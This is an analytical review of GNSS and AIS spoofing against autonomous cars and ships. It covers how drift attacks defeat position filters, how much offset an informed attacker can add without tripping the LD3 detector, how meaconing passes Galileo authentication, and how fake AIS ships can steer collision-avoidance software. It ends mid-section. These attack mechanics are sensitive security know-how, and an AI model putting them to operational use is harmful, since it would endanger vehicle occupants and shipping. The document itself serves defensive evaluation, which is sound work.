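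This makes a car a good target when it pulls away from rest or speeds up again as it leaves a turn. Turning itself seems to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues simulated turns at a constant 2 metres per second, the rate of turn changed the effect of a forged offset by less than 2% on average. On a straight road with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the same kind of offset moved the estimate about 16% further than expected. With both higher speeds and sharper turns, the excess reached 31%. In the simulations, fast cruising on a straight road also appeared to be a good moment for an attack.

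These results can be reconciled with the earlier finding that inertial readings had no significant effect, because the two groups investigated different questions. Shen, Won and colleagues looked for associations in one short recording full of sensor noise, where an effect of this size could easily go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues removed the noise and varied the motion deliberately.

The researchers tested their attack on Apollo's filter, the open-source fusion system Shenlan, and a filter of their own. The attacker skips FusionRipper's first stage and begins increasing the offset when the car accelerates or reaches a chosen speed. The comparison with FusionRipper used one Apollo recording and included deliberately large errors in the forged positions and a delay to account for the attacker's reaction time.

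| | FusionRipper | Motion-timed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road success | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Wrong-way success | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Time to reach the off-road goal (mean ± standard deviation) | 20.2 ± 12.3 s | 16.6 ± 3.6 s |
| Time to reach the wrong-way goal (mean ± standard deviation) | 24.5 ± 13.2 s | 21.8 ± 2.9 s |

The new attack is only a few seconds faster on average, but its timing is much more predictable. None of its successful runs took longer than 32 seconds, whereas some FusionRipper runs took nearly 80. The gain in success rate is harder to interpret because Shen, Won and colleagues had reported rates of 84.3% and 74.2% for FusionRipper on their Apollo recording with position errors tripled, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues report for the newer attack. The earlier test had no reaction delay, which may explain part of why FusionRipper did better there. The comparison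 supports the claim that motion-timed attacks work better under one set of conditions, but the size of the advantage could change with another recording or other settings.

The attack succeeded in every run against Shenlan, at moments the researchers had chosen because the attack worked best then. Their explanation fits this result less well because, according to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator*, Shenlan does not use GPS velocity as a measurement, while Apollo does. When Zhang and colleagues removed velocity measurements from their own filter, a forged offset had the same effect at every acceleration. Shenlan may therefore be vulnerable however the car is moving.

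Zhang and colleagues also tested a real vehicle, running Apollo on a small electric chassis at 1 to 4 metres per second on roads inside their institute that were not yet open to the public. For legal reasons, they added the false positions in software rather than transmitting a spoofed signal. The car hit the kerb during attacks on a straight and in a turn. This is a system-level result on a physical car, which FusionRipper lacked, but they report no success rate for it. The chassis can't go faster than 4.5 metres per second, so the claim about fast cruising is supported only by recordings and simulation.

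### Checking the position against the lane lines

Both attacks move the car sideways relative to the painted lines, which a camera can detect. Shen, Luo and colleagues used this fact to build a defence called LD3 (*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, 2023). Lane detection was already common in driver-assistance systems, but developers of driverless cars generally did not use it for positioning because it gives the car's position within the lane, not on the map.

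LD3 computes the car's distance from the centre of the lane in two ways. One uses the filter's position and the map, and the other uses the lane lines in the camera image. For each new camera reading $i$, let $r_i$ be the difference between the two distances. The detector keeps a running total

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $b$ keeps ordinary disagreement from accumulating. The researchers set $b$ to 0.6 metres and $\tau$ to 0.1 metres. A steady difference of 0.62 metres adds 0.02 to the total each time and triggers the alarm at the sixth reading, or after 0.3 seconds at 20 readings a second. A steady difference of 0.59 metres never triggers it. In ordinary driving the two distances stayed within 0.6 metres of each other, so a much smaller allowance would risk false alarms.

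The team tested LD3 on 562 FusionRipper attacks, each starting at a different moment in one of four KAIST recordings. Without a defence, more than 98% of the attacks succeeded. LD3 detected every attack before the car reached the lane line and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers chose $b$ and $\tau$ using these same recordings, and many of the 562 attacks cover overlapping stretches of road. On a separate 25-kilometre drive at night, with 98 attacked stretches, LD3 again missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. This test used a copy of one earlier attack because the car had no lidar.

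The tests on recordings may also make detection look earlier than it would be on a moving car. A recorded car can't respond to a false position, so the team shifted the camera's measurement by the distance the car would have moved. The filter's measurement still had an error in the opposite direction, which made the two differ by about twice that distance. In a real car, the steering keeps bringing the false position back towards the lane centre. The difference is then closer to the distance the car has moved, and the alarm could come later.

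LD3 cannot work where there are no lane lines, such as at many junctions. Shen, Luo and colleagues examined 1,813 attacks from the FusionRipper study and found that only 15, or 0.8%, had reached their goal in such places. But an attacker who knew about LD3 would have a reason to prefer junctions, which the attackers in that study did not have.

In the extended version of the LD3 paper, the researchers calculated how far an attacker who knows how LD3 works could move the car without triggering an alarm. The limit is $b + \tau$, or 0.7 metres, which puts the side of the car roughly at the lane line. An attacker who also knew where the lane detector makes mistakes could use them to move the car further undetected, up to 0.99 metres with an average mistake and 1.29 metres with a very rare one. The researchers consider this unrealistic because the attacker would need exact and immediate control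 over the filter's output.

These distances are all below the 1.3 metres that the team took as the off-road goal for local roads, based on the lane widths in its recordings. The original FusionRipper study used a goal of 0.895 metres for local roads, and an undetected error of 0.99 metres would be enough to take a car off a road that narrow.

The researchers also tested a published attack on lane detection itself, and the car still stopped safely. They did not test simultaneous attacks on the position filter and the lane detector, which they acknowledge could in theory defeat LD3. They argue that this would be very hard to carry out because known attacks on lane detection use patterns placed on the road, and an attacker cannot predict where the filter will become vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because cars accelerate away from the same stop lines and out of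 the same turns every day. Zhang and colleagues did not test their attack against LD3.

### Checking the position against the car's own motion

Another type of detector predicts the car's movement from sensors that a GPS attacker cannot affect, and compares the prediction with the movement that GPS reports. The method needs neither lane lines nor a detailed map. It works well for drones, where an attacker typically tries to cause an error of many metres.

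A sideways drift on a road is much harder to detect in this way. In the motorway test from the previous section, with a car at 90 km/h, a false drift of 0.1 metres per second changes the apparent direction of travel by 0.23 degrees and the distance covered each second by about 0.2 millimetres. A detector that measures only distance would miss the drift, and one that measures direction needs a very accurate model of the car.

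Shen, Luo and colleagues compared LD3 with SAVIOR, a motion-based detector designed for drones and small ground robots. On the same attacks, SAVIOR did only slightly better than random guessing, mainly because of its mathematical model of the car. On a local drive with many turns, the model's predicted position was wrong by an average of 1.08 metres within one second, which is more than the error an attacker needs on a narrow road. Cars are harder to model than small robots partly because of tyre friction and banked roads.

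A machine-learning model can learn some of these effects from data. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation* (Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to predict a car's movement from its speedometer, accelerometers and gyroscopes. The study included field experiments on a route through the University of Alabama campus. The researchers modelled a slow-drift attack, in which the false position gradually moves away from the true one, including through turns. The network detected the position errors with 97.3% accuracy. A second model, which checks turns against the gyroscopes, was 95.6% accurate.

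These figures aren't directly comparable with LD3's. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, and it depends on how much of the test data contains an attack. Rahman and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as low, but it would have to be very low for a car that checks its position once a second. One false alarm in a hundred checks would mean one every 100 seconds on average. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the car had moved when the alarm came, which determines whether it was still in its lane.

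The study's executive summary describes no test against an attacker who knows about the detector, though earlier work suggests that one would be useful. In *Security of GPS/INS Based On-Road Location Tracking Systems*, Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2019) studied how an attacker could secretly divert a vehicle that is tracked by GPS and checked by inertial sensors. Their algorithm searches the road network for false routes whose turns and curves match those of the route actually driven, so that the accelerometer and gyroscope readings agree with the forged GPS track. Using maps and driving data from ten cities, they found that a vehicle could end up as far as 30 kilometres from its reported destination undetected. In some cities, the attacker could reach 60% to 80% of the points in the target area.

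That attack shows that inertial checks can fail completely when an attacker plans around them. It doesn't show that a drift attack such as FusionRipper would evade the Alabama detector, because the earlier attack targets the estimate of which street a vehicle is on, while FusionRipper targets the estimate of its position within a lane.

### Stopping in the lane

Detecting an attack does not by itself keep the car on the road. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested a simple response in which the car brakes hard but continues to steer by the filter's position estimate. On one motorway recording, more than 75% of the attacks still reached their goal, although LD3 had detected every one. The car took about seven seconds to stop from motorway speed, and the position error kept growing while it braked.

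LD3 responds by braking at 4 metres per second squared and following the centre of the lane, using a second, smaller Kalman filter to blend the main filter's position with the camera's. It uses both sources because an attacker could have triggered the alarm by deceiving the lane detector, in which case switching entirely to the camera, though simpler, would leave the car exposed. The second filter assigns more uncertainty, and so less weight, to whichever source has recently shown the larger deviation from the lane centre. This reduces the influence of an attack that causes a large deviation, and the car stops within a few seconds, which limits the time available to a subtler one.

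With this response, none of the 562 attacks reached its goal. In four of them, the car crossed a lane line while braking but stopped back within its lane. The team also ran the complete Apollo software in a simulator, on four stretches of road with ten attacks each. The car always stopped in its lane, whereas without the defence it left the road or hit an obstacle.

Finally, the researchers tried LD3 on a full-size research vehicle in a car park at 2 and 4 metres per second, attacking it three times at each speed. The vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Without LD3, an operator had to stop it remotely before it hit the kerb. As in the other vehicle test, the researchers added the false positions in software. They also took the lane positions from the map and the vehicle's true location, because its software could not convert its lane detections into distances. The trial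 tested the braking and steering response on a real vehicle, but not the camera.

Stopping in a lane on a motorway is risky, but Shen, Luo and colleagues argue that it is safer than leaving the lane, provided that the traffic behind keeps its distance. A car that no longer knows its position cannot reliably find the hard shoulder. Rahman and colleagues developed an alternative that lets a car continue without satellites by estimating the distance travelled from speed and inertial data, and correcting the position whenever a camera recognises a junction. In field tests with degraded satellite signals, this reduced position errors by 85% compared with satellite navigation alone. That could help a car find its way through a city, but staying in a lane requires accuracy of a few tens of centimetres, and the percentage alone does not show whether the method achieves that.

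An attacker who knows that the car stops when it detects spoofing could also block a motorway by triggering the detector with a crude forgery. Shen, Won and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that even a perfect detector would not solve this problem. The tests of LD3 measured whether the car stayed in its lane, so such an attack would count as a success for the defence.

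## Satellite-navigation interference in field trials and in real traffic

The attacks on cars in the previous section bypassed the satellite receiver. A receiver runs checks before it passes a position to the vehicle, and these determine whether it accepts a forged signal. Only a test with real or recorded radio signals exercises these checks. Most countries allow transmitting forged signals only in very special circumstances, according to *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers of a yearly Norwegian test week of the same name. The classic field attack on a moving vehicle is still a 2013 experiment on a yacht.

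### What a receiver can check

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance, but its own clock is too imprecise for this, so it treats the clock error as one more unknown. For satellite $i$ at position $\mathbf{s}_i$, the measured distance is

$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b$$

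where $\mathbf{p}$ is the receiver's position, $b$ its clock error and $c$ the speed of light. Four satellites are enough to solve for the three coordinates of $\mathbf{p}$ and for $b$. A spoofer has to make all the measured distances agree on one false position, and this usually leaves traces.

UNOOSA (2023), a presentation hosted by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, includes a table of several of these traces and the harmless events that can also produce them. One trace is a distorted correlation peak. To find a satellite, the receiver slides a stored copy of the satellite's code along the incoming signal. The strength of the match, plotted against the copy's position, forms a triangle, which a second signal with the same code distorts. The table also includes two checks that compare the receiver's results with each other.

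| Check | Sign of a forgery | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | Signals are stronger than satellites should produce | A high-gain antenna has the same effect, and a careful attacker matches the genuine strength |
| Correlation peak | Overlapping signals distort the triangle | Reflections from buildings also distort it |
| Direction of arrival | All signals come from one point instead of from across the sky | Reflections change the direction, and the receiver needs more than one antenna |
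| Clock | The clock error $b$ suddenly jumps | A well-synchronised forgery causes almost no jump |
| Agreement between constellations | GPS gives one position and Galileo another | An attacker can forge both |
| Message authentication | The signature on Galileo's data is missing or wrong | Rebroadcast genuine signals carry a valid signature |

Several of these checks are less useful when the attacker synchronises the false signals closely with the real ones. In coherent spoofing, *Jammertest* explains, the two line up, so the receiver treats the false signals as a continuation of the real ones with a very slight shift. In incoherent spoofing, the receiver suddenly picks up a different set of satellites, which is easier to detect. But Defense Advancement's *Septentrio Details Validation of GNSS Receiver Resilience at Jammertest 2024*, a trade-press account of one manufacturer's trials, describes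 how an attacker can also jam the receiver first, so that it loses the genuine signals and picks up the false ones when it searches again. Some change is normal when a receiver recovers from losing every signal, so a jump is then less suspicious.

### Why rebroadcast signals pass authentication

The Galileo signature mentioned earlier is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Many existing receivers need only new software to check it, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). The European GNSS Service Centre notes that every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 has needed an OSNMA-capable tachograph, the device that records driving times. OSNMA will later also carry authentication information for GPS navigation data.

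The European Space Agency (ESA) took receivers with OSNMA to earlier editions of Jammertest, where they distinguished Galileo's genuine message from a maliciously modified one. ESA's account doesn't include the number of attempts or the error rate, so the result confirms that the mechanism works in the open air but doesn't show how reliably.

The signature shows who wrote the message but not when the signal should have arrived, and the receiver computes its position from arrival times. Meaconing exploits this. The attacker captures genuine satellite signals at one place and rebroadcasts them from another, with their signatures intact. Suppose the attacker's receiving antenna is at $\mathbf{a}$, and the signals reach the victim after an extra delay $\tau$, which is the same for every satellite. The victim then measures

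$$\rho_i' = \lVert \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,(b + \tau)$$

This is the original equation with $\mathbf{a}$ in place of $\mathbf{p}$ and a larger clock error. The victim's receiver therefore computes the position of the attacker's antenna as its own and treats the whole delay as clock error. All the distances are consistent with one another, and the signature is valid.

The clock can still give the attack away. If the extra delay is 10 microseconds, the time a signal needs to travel 3 kilometres, the clock error jumps by that amount. A receiver whose clock wanders by at most half a microsecond per second would notice such a jump while tracking continuously. After one minute of jamming, however, its clock could have wandered by 30 microseconds, and the jump would look normal. (These figures are illustrative.)

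Simple meaconing gives an attacker little control over a vehicle's path, because the false position is that of the attacker's antenna. In a simulation in *Secure PNT with Sensor Fusion and Machine Learning* (Bensch, Mittmann and colleagues, 2023), simple meaconing made the reported position jump, while a coordinated attack moved it smoothly away from the true one. A position filter with low estimated uncertainty would normally reject a jump of many metres as an outlier. The gradual offsets in FusionRipper require control over the timing of each satellite's signal.

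An attacker with that control could still attach Galileo's genuine, signed messages to the mistimed signals. The planned authentication of the ranging signal would make this harder, because the attacker would have to reproduce an authenticated code as well as the message. Authentication alone would not expose a complete copy of the genuine signal, which would contain that code too, so the main clues would still be the copy's delay and direction of arrival.

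### A yacht steered off its course

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin took control of a 65-metre yacht's course in the Mediterranean by transmitting false GPS signals to its antennas. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes the experiment. The researchers ran it from on board with the captain's cooperation, so it shows how the ship and a detector respond to a false position, but not how hard it would be to deceive the receivers from another vessel.

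As in the attacks on cars, the correction caused the deviation. The yacht appeared to drift slowly to one side of its planned line, so the captain steered to the other side and took it off course. Mariners routinely make such corrections because wind and currents push ships sideways. They estimate this drift by comparing a GPS fix with a dead-reckoning position, which is calculated from the last known point, the compass heading and the speed through the water. A false GPS fix therefore gives them a wrong estimate of the drift.

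The experiment had three stages. In the first, the false position drifted sideways at 0.5 metres per second. At the yacht's assumed speed of 15 knots, a course error of about four degrees produces the same sideways movement. Once the yacht was 200 metres off its planned track, the researchers increased the drift to 2 metres per second. They stopped the drift at 700 metres, and the yacht continued parallel to the track. Throughout, the captain kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned track.

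Bhatti and Humphreys also built a detector that compares GPS with dead reckoning at regular intervals. It is a two-dimensional version of the outlier test described earlier. If $\nu$ is the difference between the two positions and $S$ the expected covariance of that difference, the detector computes

$$q = \nu^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \nu$$

and raises an alarm when $q$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The threshold depends on how often the crew will tolerate a false alarm. For tests $T_s$ seconds apart and an average of $M_F$ seconds between false alarms, the distribution of $q$ gives

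$$\lambda = -2 \ln \frac{T_s}{M_F}$$

The interval between tests matters more than it might seem. If the tests are too close together, the ship drifts so little between them that a false current looks like a real one. If they are too far apart, the ship can leave its corridor before the next test. Bhatti and Humphreys measure this trade-off by the mean integrity risk, which is the probability that an attacked ship passes a chosen limit $L$ before any alarm, averaged over all the moments at which the attack could begin:

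$$\overline{I} = \int_0^1 P(\text{no alarm before } L \mid t_0 = \beta T_s)\, d\beta$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the attack and $\beta$ is its position within a test interval. They then choose the $T_s$ that gives the lowest risk against the worst drift speed in a plausible range. With a 3-kilometre limit and one false alarm a month, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the worst attack still had a 67% chance of success. The risk fell to nearly zero at a limit of 7 kilometres and rose above 90% at 400 metres or less.

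For the yacht's 200-metre corridor, the best interval was about 250 seconds and the risk was 90%. A rough calculation with the paper's typical values shows why. Over 250 seconds, ordinary currents make dead reckoning uncertain by about 40 metres in each direction. Allowing one false alarm a month sets the threshold at 4.3 times that uncertainty, or about 180 metres. A drift of 0.5 metres per second adds up to only 125 metres in one interval, so the detector would usually accept it. A drift of 2 metres per second adds up to 500 metres, well above the threshold.

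The recorded data were consistent with this. After the voyage, the researchers ran the detector on the yacht's logs five times, starting the sequence of tests at a different time in each run. The detector never detected the slow stage before the yacht was 200 metres off its line. It detected the faster stage before 700 metres in four of the five runs. All five runs used data from the same voyage, so they are not independent trials. The yacht's speed sensor was not working, so the researchers assumed a constant speed.

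More sensors would help only if they provide a position that the attacker can't influence. A second GPS receiver would report the same false position. Matching the radar image of the coastline to the chart can provide a separate check, but tides and imprecise charts often make the match poor, and many crews do not trust it. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its GPS antenna cable came loose and the system switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The displayed position was wrong by 31 kilometres, but the crew still trusted it after missing one expected buoy and misidentifying another.

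Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any detector using GPS and the usual navigation sensors could catch a subtle attack in time. They recommended adding a receiver that checks the signals themselves, preferably with two antennas to measure which direction they come from. Their model treats a track-keeping autopilot and a human helmsman as the same kind of controller, so the result also applies to an autonomous ship that steers by GPS. This was a system-level test, unlike the later car trials, because real spoofing signals made the ship physically leave its corridor.

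### Live jamming and spoofing in Norway

Jammertest takes place every September around the village of Bleik on the Arctic island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the transmissions. The 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*. One area is used for powerful jamming, meaconing and synchronised spoofing, and another for small jammers of the kind sold illegally online. In a third, vehicles drive in a motorcade with jammers or a mobile spoofer among them. Aircraft also fly landing approaches under jamming at the local airport.

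The organisers publish a catalogue of tests beforehand and a log of what was transmitted afterwards, so participants can match each receiver error to the signal that caused it. They can return the next year to check whether a repair worked. But the organisers do not collect information about weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their findings, so the published record may favour equipment that did well. For example, Defense Advancement reports that Septentrio's receivers kept the correct position on a coastal road under meaconing while competing receivers gave false ones, a comparison in which Septentrio has an obvious interest.

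*Jammertest 2024* (Bni Lam, Otero Villamide and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Space Agency, reports 2024 tests of an array of antennas whose combined signals can cancel whatever arrives from a chosen direction. As the jamming power rose in steps, the array suppressed the jamming by 55 decibels, a factor of about 300,000. In a motorcade test, it suppressed a spoofing signal by 40 decibels, a factor of 10,000, while a receiver with a single antenna accepted the false position.

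That spoofing attack was fairly easy to detect. The false position stayed fixed at the starting point while the vehicles stood still for ten minutes and then drove for ten, so wheel speed alone could have revealed the contradiction. The attack forged only GPS, and according to *Jammertest* the mobile spoofer in use until 2024 was not synchronised with satellite time. The array responds to the direction of a signal, so its performance doesn't depend on how plausible the false position is, but the test provides little evidence of how other defences would handle a slow, coherent drift. Suppression is also only a component-level measure.

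Bni Lam and colleagues also tried a lens antenna with 16 beams, each connected to its own receiver. Normally, the receiver whose beam pointed at a satellite received that satellite most strongly. During spoofing, several beams pointing in different directions received the signal at the highest strength, a pattern that could reveal an attack. The price and size of such antennas matter more for cars than for ships. Bhatti and Humphreys make the same point about their two-antenna receiver.

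An open-air transmission never reaches two receivers under exactly the same conditions, so recordings are valuable for repeatable tests. ESA recorded more than 100 terabytes of signals at the 2025 Jammertest event and can replay them to new equipment in its laboratory, according to Space Daily's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025), a repost of ESA's article. Manufacturers have no easy way to obtain well-documented recordings of real interference, so a two-year project that began in September 2026 will build dedicated recording equipment for the event, according to ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*.

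Bensch and colleagues had already used recordings to test receivers without transmitting anything. They drove a Volkswagen Golf through urban streets and along a motorway near Munich, recording raw satellite signals together with camera, lidar, wheel and motion data. They then used software to add meaconing or a coordinated drift to the recorded satellite signals. Because the receiver processed the altered signals, the test included the receiver's own checks, but it was not closed-loop.

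In one test, with the car stationary, the attack forged only the time. Both a commercial receiver and a software receiver with conventional anti-spoofing checks accepted the forged signal. It lacked the atmospheric and other errors that had remained in the position before the attack, so the reported position moved closer to the true one, and a test that measured only position error would have recorded an improvement.

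None of the published evaluations described here tested a production automated car or a robotaxi under live spoofing. ESA tested antennas and receivers on its own vehicles, and the Munich team replayed recordings. A carmaker could have tested a vehicle at Andøya without publishing the results, since Jammertest does not require participants to publish. The published results therefore show what some receivers and antennas can do, but not how a complete production car would respond.

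### Test methods and unmet needs

Several European projects in 2026 worked on how to evaluate vehicle positioning. They differ in how much they cover robustness, and most identify what manufacturers and test laboratories need rather than measure how well a receiver resists attack.

Geotrust, a French project with ESA funding, came closest to a standard test for receivers. It aimed to recommend methods robust enough for accreditation. ESA's *Certify the level of detection and mitigation of positioning systems* (2024) explains that the effects of jamming vary considerably with the type of jamming and the receiver. Manufacturers have also begun to add countermeasures such as OSNMA, and a laboratory needs to check that they work as intended. The project's partners included a specialist in satellite-navigation attacks, a supplier of automotive positioning systems and Gustave Eiffel University.

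At its final presentation in May 2026, the team covered separate assessments of resilience to jamming, countermeasures against meaconing, and spoofing detection with OSNMA, according to the agenda in ESA's *NAVISP Element 2 Final Presentation EL2-177 "Geotrust"* (2026). Separating them is sensible because meaconing can pass an OSNMA check. The agenda and project description contain no detection rates, so they support the choice of tests but not a claim about how today's receivers perform.

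A project led by the University of Warwick assessed positioning for connected and automated vehicles, especially around pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL3-033 "A Confidence Validation Network for PNT"* (2026) summarises the results, which the team presented in June 2026. The team identified about 90 attributes that affect positioning, from the choice of constellation and antenna to cyber resilience. It then built a repeatable workflow that generates satellite signals for a driving scenario, logs the receiver's output and analyses the performance.

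Tests with this workflow showed that no single number can describe how far to trust a position. A receiver might be accurate on average but deliver positions late or lose them at junctions. The workflow could support the kind of specification described earlier if an attack were added to the generated signals. The project left stronger radio stress tests and a wider range of receivers to future work, so its results do not establish robustness against spoofing.

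ESA also commissioned two parallel studies of positioning in driver assistance and automated driving. The first, presented in July, defined 49 use cases and shortlisted 24 (ESA, *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-115 bis "ADAS Technology and PNT"*, 2026). It found that emphasis was shifting from accuracy to trust. *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (Säger, Mänz and Halft, 2026) describes how the team screened 331 companies and research bodies, interviewed people in the industry and scored each use case on ten dimensions.

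Those dimensions include robustness, which covers jamming, spoofing and other interference, and integrity, which includes fault detection and how much confidence a system's estimate deserves under normal conditions. The distinction is useful because a receiver with an excellent record in ordinary driving could still accept a forged signal. The scores are the team's judgements about where technology falls short, not results from attacks on receivers.

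The second study, KENOTOM's *NAVISP-EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (September 2026), grades applications from P0, for those that do not depend on satellite positioning and related technologies, to P3, for those whose main purpose depends on precise and continuous positioning. Anti-lock brakes are P0. Automated lane keeping and automated valet parking are P2, meaning a loss of positioning may degrade the function and force the vehicle to switch to a safer mode. Automated ports are P3.

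KENOTOM identifies a second use of positioning in automated cars, besides keeping them in their lane. A highly automated car is approved to drive itself only in certain places and conditions, and it uses its position to decide whether it is still inside the approved area. A false position could therefore make the car continue where it should hand over control, or stop where it should continue. A test that measures only distance from the lane centre would miss these errors. The study does not measure how often a forged position would cause either one.

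### Persistent interference near the Strait of Hormuz

Most of the tests above begin with clean signals and add interference for minutes, but ships in the Middle East have faced interference for much longer. On 24 September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported that navigation interference persisted in the Strait of Hormuz and that recurring satellite interference in the Arabian Gulf was consistent with earlier reports. The advisory was the 99th update to a warning first issued on 1 March.

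The advisory does not separate jamming from spoofing, so readers can't tell from it how many ships lost their position and how many received a false one. A useful test would cover both. For prolonged jamming, it would measure how long the ship can navigate without satellites. Even with a perfect compass and speed sensor, the currents assumed in the yacht study would make dead reckoning uncertain by roughly 230 metres to each side after an hour, which exceeds the 200-metre limit in the yacht experiment.

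The yacht detector relies on a voyage beginning with genuine signals, as do checks for a sudden change in the clock or the set of visible satellites. Where spoofing is prolonged, a ship may restart its receiver inside the affected area, and the receiver may never register the change from genuine to false signals. Tests for such waters should include a receiver that starts under attack and one that loses its signals to jamming before the spoofing begins. They should also run long enough to check whether the receiver returns to genuine signals when the interference ends.

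The safe response also depends on the location. An automated car might slow down or stop when it detects that its position may be wrong. In the four days before the September advisory, JMIC recorded three attacks on ships in the strait, one of them fatal. Stopping there could be more dangerous for a ship than proceeding slowly using radar and visual bearings. A test that counts any stop as a pass would not account for that risk.

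### Cargo theft and the attacker on board

Attackers on land sometimes have access to the vehicle itself. Thieves have stolen more than $100 million of data-centre freight in the United States since June 2026, according to RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), which reposts part of an Ars Technica report from October. They mostly obtained the cargo through hacked accounts, fake shipments and false identities. In one of the largest thefts, they also spoofed the tracking coordinates so that nobody could follow the goods.

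The report does not specify how the thieves falsified the truck's location. They may have sent false satellite signals to the tracker or changed the coordinates after the tracker computed them. These are different attacks for a tester, because an antenna array or OSNMA could help against the first but not the second, which requires protecting the data between the receiver and the company monitoring the truck. The case is evidence that criminals falsify locations, but not that they have taken control of a truck's driving.

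Jamming has a longer record in cargo theft. RNTF, a US group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, cites a 2020 Mexican government estimate that thieves used interference devices in 85% of cargo thefts there. Mexico's law from that year targets equipment that "hinders or cancels" signals, which means jammers. The group knows of no comparable figure for the United States, and the Mexican estimate should not be used as one.

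A jammer or spoofer inside a truck stays very close to the truck's receiver, so the interference does not fade as the truck drives on. Roadside detectors may have only a few seconds to notice it. Jammertest already includes vehicles with jammers inside them. For a driverless truck, a test should also check what the remote operator sees, because the truck could follow its route while the operator's map shows it somewhere else, or leave the route while the map shows it still on course.

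## AIS spoofing and collision avoidance on autonomous ships

False AIS reports give a ship the wrong positions for other vessels, whereas false satellite signals give it the wrong position for itself. Collision-avoidance software may respond to a false report by turning the ship away from a vessel that isn't there. In simulations at the University of Genoa, an attacker used this reaction to draw a ship, on average, to within a few hundred metres of a chosen point. Like the yacht in the Mediterranean, the ship went off course because it responded correctly to false information.

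### What an AIS report contains

A ship under way broadcasts a short position report every few seconds. It contains the ship's latitude and longitude, speed, course, heading and rate of turn, and whether it is under way or moored. Kessler and Zorri, in *AIS Spoofing*, a tutorial for researchers, give the interval on a steady course as ten seconds below 14 knots, six seconds up to 23 knots and two seconds above that. Every six minutes, another message adds the ship's name, call sign, type, dimensions and destination. Receivers within about 20 to 30 nautical miles can pick these messages up. (A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.)

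AIS gives receivers no way to verify a message. Kessler and Zorri describe four weaknesses in the protocol. A message includes nothing to confirm the reported position. It doesn't record when it was sent, so someone can replay an old one. It also has no proof of who sent it and no signature to reveal changes made in transit. In April 2024, a chart display of the Florida coast near Daytona Beach showed about a dozen ships. Two were replays of tracks from early 2021, and nothing on the screen distinguished them from the others.

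The usual list of threats to AIS goes back to *A Security Evaluation of AIS*, a 2014 study by Balduzzi, Wilhoit and Pasta for the security company Trend Micro. They built their own software-based transmitter and examined both the radio system and the websites that collect AIS data. They sorted the threats into three groups. Spoofing creates fake ships, buoys, distress beacons or weather reports. Hijacking alters the messages of a real station. Disruption stops AIS from working, for example by reserving all the transmission slots in an area so that nobody else can send.

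One attack on the list applies directly to autonomous ships. The attacker fakes a vessel on a collision course, which sets off an alarm, and the target ship turns away, possibly onto a rock. Balduzzi and colleagues present the grounding as a possibility. They studied messages and equipment but did not establish how a ship's steering software would respond.

### Real ships in false places, and ships that do not exist

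A false AIS position can come about in three ways. First, the crew of a real ship can falsify its reports to hide illegal fishing or trade that breaks sanctions. In December 2021, for example, the oil tanker *Tulip* broadcast one track while satellite images showed it following another.

In the second case, the crew is honest, but the ship's satellite receiver has accepted a false signal and its AIS transmitter broadcasts the wrong position. Raymaker and colleagues used AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels to measure how common this is worldwide. Nearby ships often accept the same false signal. In a meaconing attack, ships that are miles apart can all report the same position, so each ship's software computes a distance of zero to the others.

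In the third, someone fakes signals from a ship that does not exist. On 22 November 2026, an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan* appeared on MarineTraffic and some other ship-tracking services, apparently leaving the Persian Gulf. The next day it appeared to have passed the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz, where ships already faced satellite interference. According to *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg story in gCaptain, it would have been the first to do so since the blockade resumed in July. The ship had no record of any earlier voyage and no IMO number, which a real ship keeps for its whole working life. MarineTraffic concluded that the reports were spoofed, and analysts doubted that the ship existed.

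The *Khat Shekan* confused people who watch oil shipments, but there is no report that it affected an autonomous ship, and it may not have affected any ship. Balduzzi and colleagues found that an attacker can insert an invented ship into tracking websites by radio or through software, and it is unclear from the story how the tanker's reports got there. A ship's collision-avoidance software normally uses the ship's own receiver, so it would not pick up a forgery that existed only online.

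A registry check would have exposed the *Khat Shekan*, but an attacker can also give an invented ship the identity of a real one. In June 2021, AIS showed the warships HMS *Defender* and HNLMS *Evertsen* sailing from Odessa towards a Russian naval base in Crimea, while photographs showed both still moored in Odessa.

Analysts often expose fake AIS tracks by checking satellite images or noticing that a ship's speed never changes. Kessler and Zorri point out that small random variations in speed would hide the second clue, and that a fake track only has to last long enough to do its damage. If the track shows a ship on an apparent collision course, that can be less than half an hour.

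### How a false report leads to a turn

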